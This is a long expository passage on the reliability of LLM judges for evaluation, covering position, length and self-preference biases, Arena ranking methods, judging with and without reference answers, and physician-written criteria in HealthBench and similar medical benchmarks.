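Tied scores, which may have held LLM judges back on single translations, are a common problem in pointwise grading. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed a way round this. Their judge receives a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence, and first writes out its own list of evaluation steps. It then grades the output from 1 to 5. A language model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, so the researchers used the probability of every possible grade:

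score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 10% probability of a grade of 2, 50% of a 3 and 40% of a 4. The summary's score is the weighted average, 3.3. If the probabilities for another summary are 30%, 60% and 10%, its score is 2.8. Without the weighting, both would most likely get a 3. GPT-4 did not output its probabilities at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times on each output and used the share of runs that gave each grade.

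They tested the method on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Its average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.514, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and 0.474 for the best earlier metric, a model trained to evaluate text by answering questions about it. Most of the gain came from using GPT-4, since the correlation was still 0.502 without the probability weighting and 0.500 without the written steps. A correlation of about 0.5 is a large improvement on word overlap, but the judge and the human raters still differ on many individual summaries.

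### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each judge every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.

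This was a hard test, because order may be the only basis for choosing between near-identical answers. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 99% of verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped. But the bias was worst on the kinds of question that have no answer key. Swapping the order left 86% of verdicts unchanged on maths and coding, compared with 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

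The standard remedy is to run the judge twice with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls and produces more ties. An evaluator who only needs to rank models can instead randomize the order of each pair. Some verdicts will still be wrong, but the errors will favour each model about equally often. Adding three examples of good judgments to the instructions raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but did not noticeably improve its agreement with people. Norman and colleagues found the same problem in judges newer than those of 2023.

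### Length bias

Length bias is harder to measure, since a longer answer may be better. Zheng and colleagues therefore made answers longer without adding content. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

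Even a mild bias matters if developers can exploit it. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports the share of wins. Developers could raise their score by making their models give longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this with regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods, explains that the regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two answers. The part due to length is then removed and the share of wins recalculated.

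Suppose a model beats the baseline 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and its answers are always 200 words longer. If, according to the regression, 200 extra words multiply the odds of winning by 1.5, the corrected odds are 1 to 1, and the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. But Arena voters also like long answers, so the higher correlation does not show that the correction removed the right amount of length bias. The regression also does not separate padding from useful detail. If judges prefer a model's longer answers because they contain more correct information, the correction will remove some credit the model deserves.

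Length control does not protect against every weakness, since even empty replies have won high scores from LLM judges.

### Self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited to establish a bias. Liu, Iter and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5's summaries than to those of professional writers, even among pairs where people had preferred the writer's. However, the human graders barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07.

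The difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing only answers of equal quality. Their study had four steps:

1. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10.
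2. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.
3. Each model compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own both times.
4. They subtracted a baseline: how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons. Its baseline was 43%, so its self-preference was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of comparisons and had a baseline of 42%, so its self-preference was −0.23. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

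Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's own answers and its self-preference. They also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers that were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the thirteen models that did so at least 80% of the time, only three were roughly neutral, while six clearly favoured themselves and four clearly favoured others. The results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that stronger models tend to show more self-preference. The thirteen models all scored between 81% and 87% on the test, which is too narrow a range to reveal much of a trend either way.

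The method relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to judge which answers are equal in quality. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude may have been right to choose other models' answers. Three human experts sorted a sample of difficult cases into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove a judge's general taste in style, but it averages over every pairing of the other models' answers, so it mostly measures how decisive the judge is. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The breakdown by type of task also looks unreliable, because one Qwen model scores 0.12 overall but between 0.34 and 0.54 on the three types that made up 86% of the tasks.

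A later study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found self-preference in every judge it tested. Models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it. Judges whose answers were among the worst did this too, and neither the quality of the answers nor knowing who wrote them explained the effect. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of bias, so they do not directly contradict each other. But an evaluator cannot assume that a judge is neutral because it is strong or because an older version was neutral.

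The bias can extend to models related to the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read images as well as text. When four models based on Qwen judged one another, the judge showed a preference for the related model in nine of the 12 pairings. OpenAI's judge for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, also did worse at judging OpenAI's own models.

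Changing the judge's instructions reduces self-preference somewhat. Yang and colleagues had four self-preferring models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but one of the four, LongCat, accounted for more than half of that improvement. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

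The more common remedy is a panel of judges from different developers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed such panels and tested them using Chatbot Arena votes. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google now advises businesses to run at least two different models on the same output. A panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If eight models each rank the answers of all eight, only one of the eight judges of each answer also wrote it, so a shift of 1.22 positions shrinks to about 0.15 in the average. A ninth model that was ranked but not on the panel would get no such advantage. Discarding each judge's verdicts on its own answers and those of related models is safer, although the remaining judges can still share other biases.

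### What crowd votes measure and miss

People who vote on the Arena are the users of the answers they grade, which is an advantage over paid raters. But they are not typical users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The study also covered only helpfulness, not safety.

Many requests are too easy to separate good models. Chiang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. This may partly explain why Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, entered the November 2026 ranking with 1,503 points, level with the company's much older Claude Opus 4.6.

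Voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the Arena, introduced style control, which applies the idea behind length-controlled AlpacaEval to human votes. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula to include the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates how much each difference affects votes and removes these effects from the ratings. Arena reported that with style control, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew level with the best version of ChatGPT.

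Style control corrects only for features it counts, such as headings, so a flattering or overconfident tone can still win votes. It also has the same limitation as length control, because a list may be the clearest way to answer a question.

Developers can also influence the ranking by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised testing several private versions of a model on the Arena and publishing only the best result. This inflates ratings even if the versions are equally good. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the rating of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If a developer tested ten identical models with that margin, the highest rating would on average be about 8 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Collecting new votes for the published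 version would remove this error. But if the versions differ in style, the developer may also have picked the one that best suits the voters' taste, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

### How the Arena ranks models now

The site, now called Arena, still uses Bradley-Terry ratings for its main ranking, and its code can also adjust for style. According to Arena's *ranking method*, each model now has a raw rank, which is its place by rating, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places it could hold given all the models' margins of error. In the *Arena-Rank* example, the interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 1,073 to 1,086 and overlaps with those of the next five models, so o3's true place could be five lower than its raw rank.

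Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also lists separate rankings for text, web development, images and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). The agent ranking uses a percentage instead of a Bradley-Terry rating, and IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores between rankings. With separate rankings, a developer choosing a model for programming can ignore votes on film recommendations, but the web development ranking still depends on what voters notice when they look at the result.

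## Specialist questions: judges without a reference answer

Few Arena visitors could tell whether a diet plan is safe for someone with diabetes, though they can tell whether a film recommendation appeals to them. Studies since 2024 suggest that an LLM judge often does not grade such a plan as a specialist would unless it has a correct answer to compare with, even though its training data contains more about diabetes than any visitor has read.

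### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered them all. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each request in their own field and explained their choices. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to act as an expert in the field. The researchers also recruited ten lay users per field online.

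| Graders | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 "as an expert" and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 "as an expert" and lay users | 76% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 68% and 64%, which are the results with the expert instructions. Random guessing would give 50%.

All the GPT-4 figures are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 comparisons per field would produce. If so, the expert instructions raised agreement by one pair in each field, and GPT-4 agreed with the lay users on only four or five more pairs than with the specialists. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay users and specialists (p < 0.0001), but 25 pairs per field would be too few to support that.

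The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to an answer for a person with diabetes because it did not make clear the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed problems like these and mostly repeated details from the request and the answers.

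GPT-4 also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one. The specialists often preferred short answers, and one psychologist pointed out that a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long list of symptoms worrying. On clarity, the expert instructions lowered GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists from 70% to 40%, though this comparison used only about ten pairs.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay users because the ratings used to train models come mostly from lay people. If so, model judges should also agree more with non-experts in other fields. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, provide some evidence on this from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. On the datasets with graded scores, all 11 models they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts.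 Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative.

However, the experts and non-experts mostly rated different things. For instance, non-experts rated how plausible a reply in a telephone conversation was, and GPT-4o's correlation with them was 0.66. Experts rated English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 competition, where the correlation was 0.22. The difficulty of the task could explain the gap.

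One dataset allows a fairer comparison, because experts and crowd raters both labelled the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Of the six models with published scores on it, three agreed slightly more with the experts, two with the crowd, and one equally with both. But every kappa was close to zero or negative, so no model agreed with either group much more than chance would predict. JUDGE-BENCH therefore does not settle whether model judges agree less with experts than with other raters.

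### Finance questions, with and without a reference

Specialists and judges can disagree because they have different tastes or because the judge doesn't know the subject. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause by asking only whether answers were correct. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's first-year accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

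Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people who could see the reference answers marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. People had already marked these models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human verdicts when it graded one answer at a time.

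| Judge | Judge knew the answer, no reference | Judge knew the answer, human reference | Judge got it wrong, no reference | Judge got it wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, none of the judges did much better than chance when grading questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. These questions were probably also harder to grade, but that can't fully explain the result, because giving the judges a reference sharply raised kappa on the same questions. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small judge with a reference, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

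A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference known to be correct. In pairwise grading, giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 when that answer was right, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when the answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer errors in grading maths when it wrote its own solution first, but this worked because GPT-4 could solve those problems. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

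*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) makes the same point in its title about judges that must answer the question themselves before they grade. It also examined 27 ready-made judge configurations in nine software packages and found that only 13 supply a reference answer.

### What a wrong reference does

Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that people edited to contain a mistake and a different final answer. The next table shows kappa averaged over the five judges for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

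| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The edited references harmed judging far more than irrelevant ones did, mainly because judges used them to reject correct answers. The result in the second row helps anyone with a small budget, since an expert usually takes less time to check a model's answer than to write one. But Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own answers more if it also wrote the reference.

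Judges do not always follow the reference. In a few cases in *No Free Labels*, a judge detected the error in a reference and graded correctly anyway. Lee et al. (2026) deliberately replaced correct references with incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Departing from the reference is harmless when the reference is wrong and the judge is right, but when the judge is wrong, it may override the correction the reference was meant to provide.

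### Why judging depends on answering

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of a judge without a reference answer. In this model, a question has k possible answers, one of which is correct.

1. The judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability c. If it is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
2. The judge accepts the answer it is grading only if the two match.

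The judge therefore accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Chen and colleagues measure the judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

A judge that gets 70% of four-option multiple-choice questions right accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.80. A judge that gets 25% right does no better than guessing and has an AUC of 0.50.

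This is an upper limit, because models often make the same mistakes. If the 70% judge shared enough of these mistakes to accept 40% of the wrong answers, its AUC would fall to 0.65. A judge that accepted wrong answers as often as right ones would be useless, however many questions it could answer. In the experiments, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science.

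The model assumes that checking an answer requires solving the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes false, since a judge may spot a wrong unit or a bad step in a proof without knowing the solution. A judge that could not write a good diet plan might still notice peanuts in a plan for someone with a peanut allergy. The model also covers only questions with a single correct answer.

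### Why ignorant judges are lenient

In practice, judges that lack the answer tend to accept too much. Chen and colleagues' model incorrectly predicts that a judge that rarely knows the answer will reject most of what it grades, because it will rarely find a match.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM judges in three languages. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it would grade, then had it grade answers with and without a reference, varying where the reference appeared in the instructions. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with a subset of human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements.

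The same leniency appears in numerical scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single responses without a reference and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to how strong most responses look in isolation. A judge without the relevant knowledge can assess only the writing, so it has no basis for marking down a fluent response.

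A lenient judge helps a weak model that writes confident wrong answers more than it helps a strong model whose answers are mostly right. The judge will therefore understate the gap between them, much as the partial judge in the first section favoured model B.

### How judges do when they have the answer

With a reference answer, many judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 judges, all given references, graded 1,994 answers to questions on topics such as technical support and company documents. Three people graded the same answers, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.80. The 27 judges that passed both of the study's tests came close to that figure or slightly exceeded it. The strongest models were not the best judges. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, reached 0.81, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77.

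*Judge's Verdict* calls its human graders experts, and they had degrees and relevant experience. But both they and the judges had the reference answer, so they were mainly comparing two texts, which people without specialist knowledge can also do. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, two of the authors graded model answers against official answers and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. They report that this was feasible without specialised legal expertise. Agreement in such studies shows that judges can match answers to a key that already contains the expertise.

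References also change the kind of error that judges make, from leniency to strictness. In 10.8% of cases in *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected an answer that people had accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. It often rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 66 overly strict verdicts and 5 overly lenient ones among 624. Most of the overly strict verdicts occurred where the reference was incomplete, such as when it listed only some of the acceptable answers.

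This makes references risky for open-ended tasks, where every reference is incomplete in that sense. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Showing them only the reference summary was no better than showing them neither. Presumably the judges treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

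For such tasks, it may be better to give the judge the source material. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, on a collection of claims that should agree with a source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the source scored 0.775, higher than the best judge without it, which scored 0.587. For the diabetes question, the nearest equivalent would be to give the judge current dietary guidelines, though none of these studies tested that. Physicians could also write down what a good answer must contain, an option the next section covers for medical advice.

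### Do newer judges still need help?

Most of these judges are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and no judge in *No Free Labels* is newer than early 2025. Models that can answer more questions are also better judges, as we would expect if judging requires the same knowledge as answering.

JudgeBench (not the same as JUDGE-BENCH) asks judges to choose the correct answer from difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *Judge's Verdict* notes that many strong judges scored only slightly above chance when JudgeBench appeared in 2024. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus scored about 95%, and a much smaller judge, Kev-4B, reached 88% with a reference answer. But the reference answer hurt Kev-4B on a set of tasks about following precise instructions, where it scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

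Small judges still fail on narrow specialist material when they have no answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used 755 numerical questions about a type of solar cell. Without the key, two open judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Somewhat larger recent models also grade less reliably without an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. Reliability was 0.89 when the judges had the official answer, with or without the rest of the marking scheme. Without the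 official answer, it fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Lin had no human graders, so these figures show how far the judges agreed with one another, not whether they were right. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded only with the official marking schemes, so they might cope better than Luna and Sonnet without them.

Some recent judges are also still lenient. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five recent judges with human specialists, and four of them gave higher scores than the specialists did. The exception, GPT-5.4, was also the closest to the specialists overall.

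A judge with the necessary knowledge can still disagree with a specialist about how much an error matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar-exam question that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 point for that reason, while two others gave it 7 and 8. Unlike GPT-4 with the diet advice, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noticed the flaw and mentioned it in their explanations, but they gave the answer 5.5 or 6.

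Better judges also do not remove the problem for people who evaluate the newest models. These evaluators need hard questions, because the leading models all do well on easy ones, but judges are most likely to get hard questions wrong. A judge about as capable as the model it grades will often fail on the same questions and may make the same mistakes. Even combining the judge's verdicts with a sample of expert labels then saves few labels, as a later section explains.

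Before using a judge without references, an evaluator can at least find out how serious the problem is by having the judge answer a sample of the questions and asking a specialist to mark its answers. If the judge gets 60% right, its verdicts on the other 40% probably mean little. This check works for questions such as the accounting treatment of a lease, but not for a whole diet plan, which can be good or bad in many ways at once.

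## Medical advice: physician-written criteria graded by a model

When a question has many good answers, a single reference answer is a poor guide, but experts can write down what a good answer should contain. OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a test of medical advice that Arora, Wei and colleagues released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the test, which has 48,562 different criteria.

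Each criterion describes something a reply might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

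### How a reply gets its score

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, divided by the most it could have earned:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose the patient on warfarin from the first section asks about ibuprofen and gets this reply: "Avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer. If only ibuprofen helps, skip your warfarin that day." The table shows its scores on four invented criteria.

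| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells the patient to check with a pharmacist or doctor | +5 | No | 0 |
| Advises skipping a dose of warfarin | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply scores 7/20, or 0.35. Without its dangerous last sentence, it would score 0.75. A reply containing only that sentence would score −0.4.

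Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the test, explains that a single reply can score below zero and that only the final average is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Some other users of the method raise each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scores 0.8 on one reply and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.2 if the negative score is kept and 0.4 if it is raised to zero.

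This makes some published comparisons doubtful. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report that their company's assistant, Dr. Info, scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. GPT-5's published score was 0.46. The scoring procedure in their paper sets each reply's score to zero if it is negative, which may account for part of the gap.

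Their paper also shows how physicians can give one fault extra weight by writing two criteria for it. In one conversation, a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment. One criterion awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and another deducts 10 for not directing the user to emergency help. Dr. Info's reply didn't tell the user to get help, so it missed the first 10 points and lost another 10. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and missed 8 for giving no specific dose, for a total of −3 out of 25. Leaving out the call for help made a difference of 20 points, which may be what the physicians wanted in an emergency.

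### Experts label the question once

In the dietetics study in the previous section, specialists had to read every pair of answers, and evaluating a new model would have required hiring them again. HealthBench's physicians did most of their work before the models it now tests existed, so anyone can grade a new model against their criteria, paying only to run the judge model.

Agnoli and colleagues, whose coders had no clinical expertise, used the criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results. They sent Google 3,611 HealthBench questions in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 check the overviews against 41,180 criteria. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), partly because they were short and the physicians had written the criteria with longer chatbot replies in mind.

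The criteria also supply some of the knowledge that judges in the previous section lacked. One general criterion requires a reply to be free of factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews tested on it passed. For 2,065 overviews, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. Even among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% did so. The two criteria measure slightly different things, because advice can be unsafe without stating anything false. But when a physician has named the error, the judge mostly has to read carefully rather than rely on the medical knowledge that a general search for errors requires.

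A list of named errors covers only the ones the physicians expected, so if a new model makes a dangerous mistake that nobody thought of, only the general check can catch it.

### Does the model apply the criteria as physicians would?

OpenAI tested its judge against physicians who had graded replies using the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Two physicians graded most cases.

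OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which the first section introduced as the average of the agreement on each label:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases both graders mark "met" / (cases the first marks "met" + cases the second marks "met")

macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

Macro-F1 gives the two labels equal weight, even when one is rare. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

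GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its agreement score was 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues recomputed the score on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, they got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

That is a low standard. If two graders mark the same share of cases as met, kappa equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1, so macro-F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681 correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.36. Elangovan and colleagues found that a judge can match people who disagree this much and still get clear cases wrong.

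Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so they were not the cause. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise.

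The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for conversations that lacked important context or were ambiguously worded as for conversations with no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. People who write test questions might therefore make grades slightly more consistent by adding the missing facts. The effect would be small because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and adding the facts would spoil questions that test whether a model asks for missing information.

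The check also used only 34 criteria, all of which HealthBench applies to many conversations, such as whether a reply refers an emergency appropriately. Nearly all of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria apply to only one conversation each. Among accuracy and completeness criteria, the AI Overviews met 91% of the shared ones and 43% of the specific ones, so the check left out the kind of criterion that replies fail most often. Specific criteria may be easier to apply, though, since it is usually clear whether a reply mentions paracetamol, for example.

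### Physician checks in three newer benchmarks

Three benchmarks tested judges on criteria written for individual cases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases collected from online medical communities. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, which includes cases built from real laboratory reports. All figures in the table are macro-F1 except those in the last column.

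| Benchmark | Judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with one another | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, recomputed | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 | 3,000 |
| ClinConsensus | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 82,500 |
| ClinConsensus | Qwen3-8B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 82,500 |
| ClinConsensus | Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.826 | 0.772 | 82,500 |
| LiveMedBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 292 |
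| Med Evidence Bench | The benchmark's own LLM judge | 0.930 | 0.904 | 1,296 |

The useful comparison is between a judge and the physicians in the same row. Comparing judges across rows does not show which is best, because the replies, criteria and physicians all differ between benchmarks. Physicians also agree much more on some criteria than on others. On Med Evidence Bench, they scored 0.962 on whether a reply had calculated a clinical index correctly and 0.809 on whether it had made the right recommendations.

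On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 was a slightly worse grader than the far smaller Qwen3-8B because it was too strict. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. It rejected replies that physicians would have accepted, whereas judges without a reference answer tend to be too lenient. Its strictness lowered scores more than it changed the ranking. GPT-5.1 and the trained version of Qwen agreed on four of the top five models.

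The trained judge's impressive 0.826 may not carry over to new questions. Zheng, Li and colleagues trained it on verdicts about 12 models and tested it on replies from 11 others. Both sets appear to answer the same 250 cases, so the judge could have learned how physicians interpret those particular criteria. A hospital that wanted to use the judge on its own cases would need to test it on them first.

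LiveMedBench is the only one of the four where the judge did clearly worse than the physicians. Its check was also the smallest, with two physicians and 50 cases. GPT-4.1's scores for whole replies correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a judge that had no criteria.

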